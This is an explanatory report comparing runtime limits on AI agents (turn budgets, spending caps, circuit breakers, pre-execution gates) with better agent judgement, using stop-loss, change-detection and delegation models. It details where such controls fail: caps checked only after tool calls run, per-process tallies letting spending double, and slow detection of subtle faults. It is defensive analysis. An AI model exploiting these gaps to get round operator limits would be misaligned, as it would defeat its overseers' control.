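# Can crude runtime limits contain AI agent harm better than better agent judgement?

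## What runtime limits are and how they can be compared with better agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. The software returns each result to the model, which then chooses the next action, and this repeats until the task ends. Companies leave such agents to work unattended for hours, so an agent can repeat a mistake many times before a person sees it.

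An operator can reduce harm from an agent by improving its policy or by adding runtime limits. The agent's model, training and instructions determine its policy, which is how it chooses actions. A runtime limit is a rule that software outside the agent applies while the agent runs, and it blocks an action or stops the run whatever the agent decides. Examples include spending caps, limits on the number of steps and automatic shut-offs. Most runtime limits are simple and inexpensive, and most use no knowledge of the task. In some conditions, they might still reduce harm more than a better agent would.

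### One agent and four kinds of limit

Barking Iguana's *Putting Brakes on an Autonomous Agent*, a training post for software developers, describes an invented but ordinary case. A finance team runs an agent overnight to reconcile 300 supplier invoices. For each invoice, the agent fetches a PDF, extracts the totals, looks up the purchase order, checks the supplier's portal to see whether the goods arrived, and writes a record. One night the portal starts returning server errors. The agent reads the error, changes a parameter and tries again, about forty times per invoice. By morning it has sent 12,000 failed requests, the model bill is eleven times the usual, and the reconciliation table is empty.

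This is a persistent fault, a failure that keeps causing harm with each further action until something stops it. The team first adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to stop and report after three failed attempts. That line changes the agent's policy. The model may follow it, or it may treat a slightly different error message as a new case and try a fourth time. An instruction that works on nine out of ten nights when the portal breaks is worth having, so Barking Iguana goes too far in dismissing such instructions as worthless on those nights. But the instruction can't guarantee that the agent will stop.

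Where a guarantee could sit depends on how the loop works. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents the cycle in its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents:

1. The software sends the model the task, its instructions, a list of tools and the history so far.
2. The model replies with text, with requests to use tools ("tool calls"), or with both.
3. The software runs the requested tools and adds the results to the history.
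4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model replies without a tool call.

One pass through the loop is a turn.

An action budget is a ceiling on how many actions, calls, tokens or minutes a run may use. The software adds to a counter on each turn and compares it with the ceiling before starting the next. An invoice normally takes three or four tool calls, so Barking Iguana sets the ceiling at ten. On the bad night, that ceiling alone would cut the 12,000 failed requests to at most 3,000.

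A loss cap is a limit on money spent, lost or put at risk, and the software blocks further spending or risk once the total reaches it. For the invoice agent, the software adds up the price of the tokens after each reply and ends the run when the total exceeds the limit. This catches overspending that a turn counter misses, because processing an invoice with sixty pages of attachments can cost a lot in very few turns.

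An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, is a stop triggered by a measured condition, called the tripwire, without a human decision. Here the tripwire is four consecutive failures of the portal. After the fourth, the software refuses every call to the portal for sixty seconds, then lets one trial call through and resumes normal service if it succeeds. All the runs share one failure record, so the run for the second invoice does not have to repeat the first run's failures to trigger the halt. The halt limits the damage by cutting the night's requests to a few dozen, but the invoices stay unreconciled.

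A pre-execution gate is a fixed check that allows or rejects a proposed action before it takes effect. It runs between steps 2 and 3 and can read the tool's name and arguments. The invoice agent's access rights happened to cover a storage area that also held scanned employment contracts. A gate that allows reads only from the invoice folder would block the first attempt to open a contract. No counter would block that attempt, because a run limited to five steps can still open five contracts.

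Products differ in what happens when a limit is triggered, which affects how much work the operator loses. When a gate in Anthropic's kit rejects a tool call, the model receives the rejection in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The run continues, so what happens next again depends on the agent's policy. Other limits pause the run and wait for a person. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, gave a research agent a deliberately low spending cap of $0.10. The session stopped at $0.12, after eleven tool calls, before the agent had written any of its market brief. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

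The stop in Docker's *Budget* is final, and the operator has to edit the configuration to allow more. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run that exceeds its turn limit can either produce an error or return a prepared fallback answer. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, requires the agent to give its best answer when it reaches the limit.

### Default values

An operator who sets no limits gets the vendor's defaults, which vary widely between vendors. Most of the table's figures come from the vendors' own documentation, including Google's *Runtime Configuration*. The figures for the managed agent loop of Amazon Web Services (AWS) come from Barking Iguana, and the OpenAI figure comes from Tessl's copy of the reference for version 0.6.0. CrewAI's documentation gives 20 iterations on one page and 25 on another.

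| Product | Default limit | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | Any number of turns |
| CrewAI | 20 or 25 iterations | Iterations, execution time |
| AWS AgentCore harness | 75 iterations and 3,600 seconds per invocation | Both, plus a token ceiling that has no default |
| Google Agent Development Kit | 500 model calls per run | Zero or a negative number removes the ceiling |
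| Anthropic Agent SDK | None | Optional caps on turns and spend |
| Docker | None | Optional caps on money, tokens and working time |

The units differ slightly, but the limits still vary widely. A forty-turn spiral on each invoice would fit under a ceiling of 75 or 500. A ceiling of ten would stop it, but would also stop a good deal of legitimate work on longer tasks. LangChain, whose agent framework also has a default step ceiling, warns that complex workflows may reach it even when nothing is wrong. These numbers look more like conventions than measurements, and an operator should not take them as evidence of where a safe ceiling lies.

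### When the check happens and what it counts

Many companies put their spending controls in a gateway, a server that forwards requests to the model and counts their cost. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, a personal blog post on tianpan.co, describes the order of events. The model replies with tool calls, the gateway counts the tokens, and the agent's software runs the tools. The gateway compares the total with the budget only at the next model call, which it refuses if the total is too high. If a single reply contains three tool calls, all three run, so the agent may have booked a flight, emailed the confirmation and closed the support ticket before the cap takes effect.

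The post offers no incident data, but better sources confirm the timing it describes. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 budget overruns, includes a trial of the LiteLLM gateway, which records a call's cost only after the call returns and then rejects the next one. Anthropic warns that spending can exceed its cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

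This hardly matters for money. Avilla's session, for example, overshot by two cents. But it can matter a great deal when the limit is on actions, because a single email or deletion may do all the harm. Token counts are also a poor guide to harm. The site tianpan.co contrasts a 100-token call that deletes a customer's record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that affect nothing outside the model.

Software can check spending before a call is made. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, reserves the most that a call could use before sending it, then settles the account afterwards. This works only as well as the estimate of that maximum. In *Token Budgets*, one version of the paper's own tool reserved too little for prompts that included tools, while another measured the full message and refused the offending call before it cost anything. Even a perfect reservation covers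 only resources. *Agent libOS* acknowledges that if the accounting fails after an email has gone out, the accounting system cannot recall the email.

The counter also has to cover the whole run. While testing TokenOps, their cost-control system, Microsoft engineers found that two agents working on one task in separate processes each kept their own tally, so a $2 cap allowed $4 of spending even though every local check passed. They fixed the bug by moving the tally into one shared ledger. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, the calling software supplies the session's identifier and each new session starts a new count, so limits don't carry over between sessions. Docker's money cap doesn't count spending on models that have no listed price.

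An alert is not a runtime limit, because it stops nothing. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that at the configured amount an alert sends a notification while traffic continues, whereas a hard limit makes further requests fail. Product names have not always made this difference clear. A forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes earlier wording under which a project's "monthly budget" was only a soft threshold, and requests went through after the project exceeded it. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* also separates alerts-only budgets from enforced caps, though even an enforced cap takes effect with a delay and lets requests already under way finish. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* tells customers to check budgets before each call and not to rely on alerts afterwards. That is the right advice,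 and an operator should find out whether a product provides an alert or a hard limit.

### Crude limits, state-reading gates and judgement

A limit is crude when it reads a counter or a threshold and does not judge what the action means. The ten-turn ceiling, the spending cap and the four-failure breaker are all crude. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that manage computer networks, writes such a budget as a sum. If the tool call τᵢ has cost c(τᵢ), the run must satisfy

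c(τ₁) + c(τ₂) + … + c(τₙ) ≤ B

where B is the budget. Nothing in the inequality depends on whether the calls were sensible. An agent that writes 300 wrong totals, quickly and cheaply, satisfies it.

Some gates check more than the current request. Cedar, a policy language from AWS, evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones (InfoQ, 2026), but an extension called Dogwood lets a rule consult the session's history. In one AWS example, a rule permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came through within the previous hour. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short programs that check a tool's arguments against the current contents of a database. On the paper's benchmark, these gates raised task success as well as safety, because the actions they blocked would have silently corrupted the data and made the task unrecoverable.

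State-reading gates of this kind fall between crude limits and judgement. A person writes part of their thinking about the task into a fixed rule, which can catch a wrong action on the first attempt. But someone has to write the rule for each task, and it covers only the errors its author foresaw. A Dogwood rule that only counts calls is still a crude limit. With judgement, a model or a person reads the proposed action and decides whether it is wise. The success of a gate that reads the database is therefore not evidence that a step counter works.

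### What a fair comparison needs

Microsoft's own test of TokenOps compared runs with and without its controls. Over 27 trials, the controls cut total spend by 78.9%, from $1.839 to $0.388, and raised the share of runs that finished under the cap from 67% to 96%. These results are promising, and the comparison is a reasonable way to check whether the controls have any effect, but the test didn't include a better agent. The controls weren't purely crude stops, either. TokenOps can switch a run to a cheaper model or tell the agent to answer from what it already has, and these steps may have saved more than halting runs did. The completion measure also favours the controls, because it counts an uncontrolled run that finished above the cap as a failure, however good its answer.

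A proper test would run the original agent and the better agent on the same tasks, each with and without the limit. The tasks should include both ordinary nights and faults like the broken portal, in realistic proportions.

Such a test should report average loss separately from tail loss, meaning the rare, very large losses. If the portal breaks once a year, a circuit breaker may barely change the average loss and still prevent the largest one. Better training could reduce small errors on every invoice without preventing the same disaster when something unfamiliar fails. The Microsoft figures are totals and averages, so they don't measure tail loss, even though runaway runs are the reason for having the controls.

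The comparison should also count the limit's own errors. A missed stop occurs when a limit fires too late, or not at all, on a run that does harm. A false stop occurs when a limit fires on a run that would have ended well. Avilla deliberately caused a false stop with a ten-cent cap. It did little damage because the run was paused and its work preserved, whereas ending the run would have wasted everything the agent had gathered. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports such a loss. After the turn limit fired, the results of tool calls that had apparently finished could not be retrieved. False stops can also be frequent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which measures how precisely such guards fire, cites an offline replay in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. Few operators could tolerate that rate if each firing ended the run, and they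 can use mathematical models to calculate how low it has to be.

The remedies also differ in the money and work they require. Post-training (further training of an existing model, here to improve its decisions in one kind of task) takes data, computing power and testing. A stronger model usually costs more on every call. Lowering a limit takes one line of configuration, but more elaborate limits take more work. Somebody must build and maintain Barking Iguana's full design, which has a shared breaker and a spending total that the software checks on every turn. The strictest mode of TokenOps has to read a shared record before every call. Someone also has to investigate each false stop.

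An operator can use both runtime limits and a better agent, so the practical question is how much each adds to the other. If a better agent reliably gives up after three server errors, a ten-turn ceiling adds nothing when the portal fails, though it may still help a great deal with a fault that nobody trained the agent to handle. Similarly, if a tight circuit breaker is already in place, teaching the agent not to retry gains little, but teaching it to read invoice totals correctly is as valuable as before, because a counter cannot detect a wrong total.

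## Mathematical models of when stopping reduces losses

A stop-loss rule is a crude limit that requires an investor to sell once an investment has lost a set amount, however good its prospects look by then. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, showed that such a rule can raise or lower the investor's expected return, depending mainly on whether a loss makes further losses more likely. The same condition largely determines when a runtime limit on an AI agent is worth having.

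### The stopping premium

Kaminski and Lo start with a portfolio whose average return, μ, is higher than the return on a safe asset, r_f. The difference, π = μ − r_f, is the risk premium, the average reward for taking the risk. If the portfolio's returns over the last J periods add up to less than −γ, the investor moves everything into the safe asset. The investor moves back after any single period in which the portfolio gains at least δ.

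The stopping premium is the expected return with the rule minus the expected return without it. The two differ only while the investor is out of the portfolio, so

stopping premium = p₀ × (r_f − E[r | out])

where p₀ is the share of time the investor spends out and E[r | out] is the portfolio's average return during that time. The rule pays only if the portfolio does worse than the safe asset while the investor is out of it. The size of the loss before the exit doesn't appear in the formula, because selling does not recover it.

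If returns follow a random walk, each period's return is independent of earlier ones. A past loss then does not help predict the next return, so E[r | out] is μ and the stopping premium is −p₀π, which is negative if the rule ever fires. If the portfolio earns 6% a year, the safe asset earns 2% and the investor is out of the portfolio a quarter of the time, the rule costs one percentage point a year. It may still make returns less volatile, because the investor holds less of the risky asset.

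Momentum changes the result. Kaminski and Lo model it with

r_t = μ + ρ(r_{t−1} − μ) + noise

where a positive ρ means that a bad period tends to follow a bad period. For reasonable settings of the rule, they derive an approximate lower bound on the stopping premium per unit of time spent out: −π + ρσ, where σ is the volatility of returns. The rule therefore adds value if ρ is at least π/σ, which is the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, or reward per unit of risk. Both have to refer to the same time scale. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1.00 is only about 0.29 in monthly terms, which makes the hurdle lower than it first looks. If ρ is negative, losses tend to reverse, and an investor who sells after a loss misses the rebound as well as the risk premium.

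Their last model switches between a good regime with average return μ₁ and a bad regime with average return μ₂. Let a be the rule's accuracy, the share of stopped time that falls in the bad regime. The stopping premium is zero or better when

a ≥ (μ₁ − r_f) / (μ₁ − μ₂)

The worse the bad regime, the less accurate the stopping rule has to be. But if even the bad regime returns more than the safe asset, the right-hand side exceeds one and no stopping rule can help. Of the models, this one is closest to the case of the invoice agent and its broken portal.

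### The test on futures prices

Kaminski and Lo tested the rule on daily futures prices from January 1993 to November 2011. The investor held S&P 500 futures and moved into ten-year Treasury futures when the rule triggered the switch. The S&P 500 futures returned 7.3% a year with a volatility of 19.5%, while the Treasury futures returned 1.2% a year. The tests used windows of three days to more than two years and loss thresholds of 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations.

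Stopping rules applied to daily or weekly returns mostly lowered the overall return, while rules applied to monthly or longer periods could raise it. In one version, a monthly rule raised the return by 1.5% and cut volatility by 5%, which improved the Sharpe ratio by as much as 20%.

The paper's estimates for the two regimes help explain why such a simple rule could work. Stocks returned 22.3% a year in the good regime and lost 39.0% a year in the bad one. With Treasury futures as the safe asset, the accuracy formula gives a required accuracy of (22.3 − 1.2) / (22.3 + 39.0), or about 34%. The paper also lists a probability of 0.72, apparently the share of time in the good regime. If so, an investor who stopped at random would hit the bad regime 28% of the time, and the rule had to hit it only slightly more often.

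The test is encouraging, but 1.5% is a favourable result from a large grid of settings, in one market and before trading costs. The evidence for momentum is also weak at short horizons. The paper's summary statistics list a daily autocorrelation of −0.06 for the S&P contract, although the text describes it as positive. A slightly negative figure would fit the poor results of the short-term rules.

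### What tight stops cost

Later work that included trading costs found that tight stops did badly. *Dynamic trading and behavioral finance* (Remorov, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Lo supervised, applied stop-loss rules to a large sample of US stocks. Unless a stock's returns had enough momentum, tight stops tended to do worse than holding the stock, because the investor traded too often. The journal version, *Stop-loss strategies with serial correlation, regime switching, and transaction costs* (Lo and Remorov, 2017), reports the same results, so the two are one piece of evidence. *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk* found that stops that move up with the price reduced the risk of large losses, but after trading costs this advantage disappeared for stops tighter than 10%.

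CFA Institute's *Why Tight Stop-Losses Often Hurt Investors* (2026) simulated 500 investors who bought the S&P 500 on random dates between 2000 and 2005. Cumulative returns fell sharply when the stop-loss was tighter than the best setting, but only gradually when it was wider. An investor who is unsure where to set a stop-loss should therefore err towards a wider one.

A stop can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about the worst outcomes, even if it lowers the average return. Jeon and Masturzo (2025), in *Stop the Losses!*, first checked the momentum condition on 900 simulated strategies. The rule broke even almost exactly where ρ equalled the Sharpe ratio, as Kaminski and Lo had predicted. They then applied stops to 25 years of data for a strategy that combined twelve smaller portfolios. No setting improved the return after costs, and the tightest stops, with full liquidation, lowered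 the Sharpe ratio from 0.93 to below zero. Yet every setting made the distribution of returns less skewed towards large losses, and looser stops did so while reducing the return only slightly. Average results were similar for AI trading agents. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), capping every loss at its declared stop barely changed expected profit.

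### From trades to agent actions

The same reasoning applies to an agent if each of its actions counts as one trading period. The model below is this report's own, and its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

**Independent errors.** Suppose each action is worth $1 to the operator and has a 1% chance of causing $20 of harm, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. The average net value is then 80 cents per action, or $80 for a run of 100 actions. A budget of 60 actions reduces that to $48. In general, if an action is worth v and its expected harm is h, a budget that removes n actions reduces expected net value by n(v − h). Any budget that takes effect therefore lowers net value as long as v is greater than h, just as any stop lowers the expected return on a random walk.

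The budget reduces harm from $20 to $12 per run by preventing work. An operator who measured only harm would think the budget was effective. An agent with half the error rate would reduce harm to $10 and raise the value of the run to $90.

**Persistent faults.** Now suppose that one run in 1,000 develops a fault and, if nothing stops it, the agent takes 10,000 harmful actions that cost $5 each. The faulty run costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $50 per run. A cap of 200 actions, which takes one line of configuration, limits the damage to $1,000 and reduces the expected loss to $1. A better agent that makes faults ten times rarer, but just as long, reduces the expected loss only to $5.

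That comparison leaves out false stops. Suppose the cap also cuts off 2% of sound runs, and each of these false stops costs c. The cap's total cost is then about $1 + 0.02c per run, which is below $5 only if c is less than $200. The general formula uses these quantities:

- q is the chance of a fault per run.
- d is the damage per harmful action.
- L is the number of harmful actions if nothing stops the fault.
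- K is the cap.
- f is the share of sound runs that the cap cuts off.
- m is the factor by which the better agent reduces faults.

Because nearly all runs are sound, the original agent with a cap beats the better agent without one when, to a close approximation,

f × c < q × d × (L/m − K)

An operator can also put the cap on the better agent. It is then worth keeping as long as

f × c < q × d × (L − K) / m

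If c is $100, false stops cost $2 per run. The cap prevents $49 of fault losses per run with the original agent, and $49/m with a better agent whose faults are m times rarer. The cap therefore reduces total losses until faults are about 25 times rarer than with the original agent.

| Agent | Expected loss without a cap | Expected loss with a cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $50.00 | $3.00 |
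| Faults 10 times rarer | $5.00 | $2.10 |
| Faults 25 times rarer | $2.00 | $2.04 |
| Faults 100 times rarer | $0.50 | $2.01 |

A moderately better agent works best with a runtime cap. If the agent is very good, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the cap's false stops, so an operator concerned only with average loss should loosen or remove the cap.

The formula also gives the highest false-stop rate an operator can accept. With c at $100, the capped original agent beats the tenfold better agent only if the cap cuts off fewer than 4% of sound runs. The generic rules in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, so they would exceed that limit. Using them would still be better than running the original agent without a cap, because the break-even rate for that comparison is 49%.

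Tail loss favours the cap more strongly. The better agent makes a $50,000 loss less frequent but no smaller, and over 10,000 runs it still has a 63% chance of at least one. The cap limits the loss from any single fault to $1,000. An operator who could not survive a $50,000 loss might reasonably keep the cap even with an agent 100 times better, and treat the extra $1.51 per run as an insurance premium.

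In the model, it's also usually safer to set the cap too high than too low. Lowering the cap by one action saves q × d, or half a cent per run. At $100 per false stop, that is worthwhile only if it cuts off fewer than one additional sound run in 20,000. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 adds $1 of expected fault losses per run, but saves $1.50 if it also reduces false stops from 2% to 0.5%.

**One irreversible action.** Finally, suppose that the whole $50,000 of harm comes from a single action, such as deleting a customer database, and that one run in 1,000 includes it. The expected loss is again $50. A typical run takes 40 actions and the deletion can occur at any point, so a cap of 200 never takes effect. A cap of 20 would prevent about half the deletions, but it would also cut off half the work. An agent that makes the mistake a tenth as often reduces the expected loss to $5, as before.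 Better judgement therefore reduces the loss far more than either cap, and the only runtime limit that can do as well is a pre-execution gate that recognises the deletion.

A count-based cap could help a little if the deletion tended to come after a long series of failed attempts. Stop-loss rules have a similar weakness, because a share price can close above the stop one evening and open far below it the next morning, before the investor can sell at the chosen level. Arratia and Dorador (2019), in *On the efficacy of stop-loss rules in the presence of overnight gaps*, included such jumps in their simulations and found that, by most measures, stops still improved risk-adjusted returns in rising markets. But an overnight gap usually causes only part of an investor's loss, whereas the deletion accounts for the operator's entire loss.

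### Whether agent errors persist

There is good evidence that real agents' errors are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that earlier mistakes in a model's history made later ones more likely, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Based on a reading of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks, the paper estimated that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) looked like self-conditioning. It cautions that judging whether a step was correct on these tasks is subjective.

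*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from software and computer-use tasks. Agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake, which usually carried through to the end of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites older figures for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap, because they make both the first failure and later ones more likely.

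Wang and colleagues also use a small model to show which improvements in an agent matter. Each run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never recovers from contamination, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. By the same equations, halving the error rate without recovery would raise survival only to about 30%. Learning to notice and undo mistakes therefore removes much of the need for a halt, because the agent's faults no longer persist.

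A crude limit is not useful just because an error persists. An agent can misread an invoice total and carry the error to the end of a run of normal length without the harm growing with each action. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. According to its annotations, rules against stalling or endless continuation could have applied to 40% of the runs but were the most direct remedy in only 14 runs. The annotations were based on transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with the rules in place. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the sample is better evidence about wrong answers than about harmful actions.

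### How quickly a halt can fire

A cap of 200 actions lets a fault cause up to 200 harmful ones. An automatic halt that responds to signs of the fault could stop the agent much sooner, but a more sensitive halt produces more false alarms. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, originally for quality control in factories.

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). After each observation, the monitor calculates how many times more likely that observation would be if a fault had begun than if everything were normal. It adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, the total tends to drift downwards before the fault and upwards after it.

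Gary Lorden asked in 1971 how short the delay could be in the worst case for a given rate of false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes his proof that Page's method comes close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. In the form that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

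delay ≈ ln(A) / D

Here A is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing is wrong. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence each observation provides once the fault has begun. The delay grows with the logarithm of A, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay when each observation is informative.

Take the invoice agent, and assume that 2% of its calls to the supplier portal fail on a normal night and 90% fail when the portal breaks. Then

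D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.98) ≈ 3.2

If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 calls, the delay is ln(100,000)/3.2, or about 3.6 calls. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than one call to the delay.

At the same failure rates, Barking Iguana's four-failure circuit breaker would raise a false alarm about once in 6.4 million calls and take about 5.2 calls to detect the broken portal, close to the formula's minimum of about 4.9. A sophisticated monitor would therefore gain almost nothing over a simple count for this fault. In the persistent-fault model, a breaker that fired after five harmful actions would reduce the loss per fault to $25, compared with $1,000 under the cap.

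Suppose instead that the portal only deteriorates, with its failure rate rising from 2% to 6%. D falls to about 0.027, and even the best possible monitor needs roughly 430 calls to detect the change if it is allowed one false alarm per 100,000 calls. The four-failure breaker would take about 82,000 calls. Crude halts are good at catching obvious faults, but subtle faults can cause a great deal of harm before there is enough evidence for any monitor to detect them.

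Real monitors often take much longer than the formula's minimum delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to language models that begin to invent facts. Each token (a word or part of a word) provided an estimated 3.5 units of evidence, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the minimum delay was ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Much of the extra delay arose because the learned score used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data.

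An agent's run may end before enough evidence accumulates to trigger an alarm. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM alarms on 2,823 agent runs and then on collections of runs from other projects. In one of those collections, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the first error. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught about 5% of failures. It caught 51% of the failures that lasted at least nine more steps.

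The thresholds also transferred poorly between models. A monitor that Dubey had calibrated on one model gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when used on another. Loops were much easier to stop. In five test runs with a loop trap, a circuit breaker ended every run at ten steps, compared with 30 steps without it.

### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

A trader who sells too early can buy again the next day, losing only the trading costs and whatever the market gained in between. Stopping an agent may leave half the invoices paid, with no reliable record of which ones. The worked model includes these consequences in c, the cost of a false stop. That cost can easily exceed $200, the point at which the tenfold better agent begins to outperform the cap. It is lowest when the run can resume, as in Avilla's trial.

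Resuming after a stop is also risky. Wang and colleagues cite the UndoBench benchmark, in which agents that retried after losing a confirmation duplicated an outside effect, such as a payment, in 53% of trials. They also found that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Stops do less damage to tasks made of small, separate steps that the software can safely repeat.

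Another option is to restart the task from scratch. According to *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021), occasional restarts shorten the average time to finish a task if the standard deviation of that time is greater than its mean. If 999 runs in 1,000 take 40 actions and one takes 10,000, the standard deviation is about 6.3 times the mean, so restarting looks very attractive. Restarts can also help when they don't shorten the average. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020) describes a random process in which restarting at a fixed time barely raises the average duration but greatly reduces the chance of an extremely long one.

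These results assume that each restart is independent of earlier runs and adds no overhead. That may be true of an agent that took an unlucky wrong turn, but it is false when the portal is broken, because the new run meets the same error. In Dubey's tests, retrying fixed most cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal. When the tool itself was faulty, the retry fetched the same bad result, and the only benefit was ending the run early.

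A stop-loss rule also differs from an action budget in that it responds to the loss itself, which is visible in the price, while the budget responds only to activity. If long runs are no more harmful per action than short ones, reaching the ceiling gives no information about how harmful further actions would be, and the result is the same as for a random walk. This is a reason to prefer tripwires that track something closer to the damage, such as failed calls, duplicate writes or money spent.

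Kaminski and Lo's framework also models a single investor whose sales do not move the price. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models stop-loss cascades, in which each forced sale lowers the price and triggers further stops. Market-wide halts have to deal with this problem. Similarly, stopping one agent could cause failures in others that depend on its work.

Operators rarely know the fault rate that the break-even formulas require. Kaminski and Lo could estimate their regimes from almost 19 years of prices. An agent that develops a fault on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 runs without a fault, and would have to start again after each major change to the model or the task. The effect of a cap is much easier to verify,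 because the operator can force the agent into a loop in a test environment and check that it stops at action 200.

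## Theory of limiting a delegate's discretion and of what a monitor can enforce

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a problem much like the operator's, which they call delegation. A principal, such as the head of a firm, leaves a decision to a delegate who knows more about it but has different preferences. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the principal cannot pay the delegate to choose differently and can only commit in advance to a set of permitted choices. An operator who cannot retrain a model is in a similar position. The theory shows how much a restriction is worth compared with a less biased delegate. Computer scientists have also studied when an outside stop adds value and which rules a monitor can enforce.

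### The best cap on a biased delegate

Holmström introduced the delegation problem in 1977. As Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*, he proved that in a simple case the best restriction is to let the delegate choose only within an interval. If the delegate always wants too much, this amounts to a cap.

Suppose a research agent answers questions that need anywhere from 0 to 100 searches, with every number equally likely. The agent can tell how many searches a question needs but always tries to run 20 more. The operator knows this but cannot tell how many searches any particular question needs. On a scale where 100 searches equals 1, the need is θ and the agent's bias, b, is 0.2. The loss is the square of the gap between the searches run and the searches needed, so without a cap it is b², or 0.040.

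With a cap of c, the agent runs θ + b searches or c searches, whichever is smaller. The best cap equals the average need among the questions on which it takes effect, which are those with θ above c − b. Their average need is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b, or 80 searches.

The cap changes nothing on questions that need fewer than 60 searches, and these contribute b²(1 − 2b) to the expected loss. On the others the agent stops at 80, so the error ranges from 20 searches too many to 20 too few. These questions contribute 2b³/3. The expected loss is therefore

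b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

which is about 0.029 when b is 0.2. Retraining the agent to reduce its bias from 0.20 to about 0.17 would achieve as much with no cap, and halving the bias would reduce the loss to 0.010.

| Agent's bias | Loss without a cap | Loss with the best cap | Share of loss removed | Bias that gives the same loss without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 53% | 0.27 |
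| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 27% | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 13% | 0.093 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 7% | 0.048 |

Halving the agent's bias cuts the loss without a cap to a quarter, but it cuts the gain from the cap to an eighth, so a cap is hardly worth setting for a nearly unbiased agent. When the bias is as large as 0.5, the best cap falls to 50 searches. The operator could then do equally well by fixing 50 searches for every question, because the agent's knowledge no longer helps.

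Under the same equations, setting a cap too tight is worse than setting it too loose by the same amount. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 80 searches. A cap of 100 still delivers half the possible gain, while a cap of 60 delivers none and anything tighter is worse than no cap. Stop-loss rules have the same asymmetry.

A cap can also become too tight because the agent improves. If an upgrade halves the bias to 0.1 and the operator leaves the cap at 80, the loss is 0.010, the same as without a cap. If the bias falls to 0.05, the old cap raises the loss from 0.0025 to 0.0046. Operators should therefore reconsider an agent's limits when upgrading its model.

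### When a simple cap is the right restriction

Later work showed that intervals remain optimal well beyond Holmström's case. Ball and Gao credit Melumad and Shibano (1991) with the case in which the bias varies with the state. An interval is still best there unless the bias is very sensitive to the state, in which case the principal should permit only two choices. Alonso and Matouschek found that intervals are optimal when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) modelled repeated dealings with a series of delegates and found that a simple threshold is optimal for almost all distributions of the state if the bias is small. However, a cap gains least when the bias is small, so even the best restriction may be worth very little.

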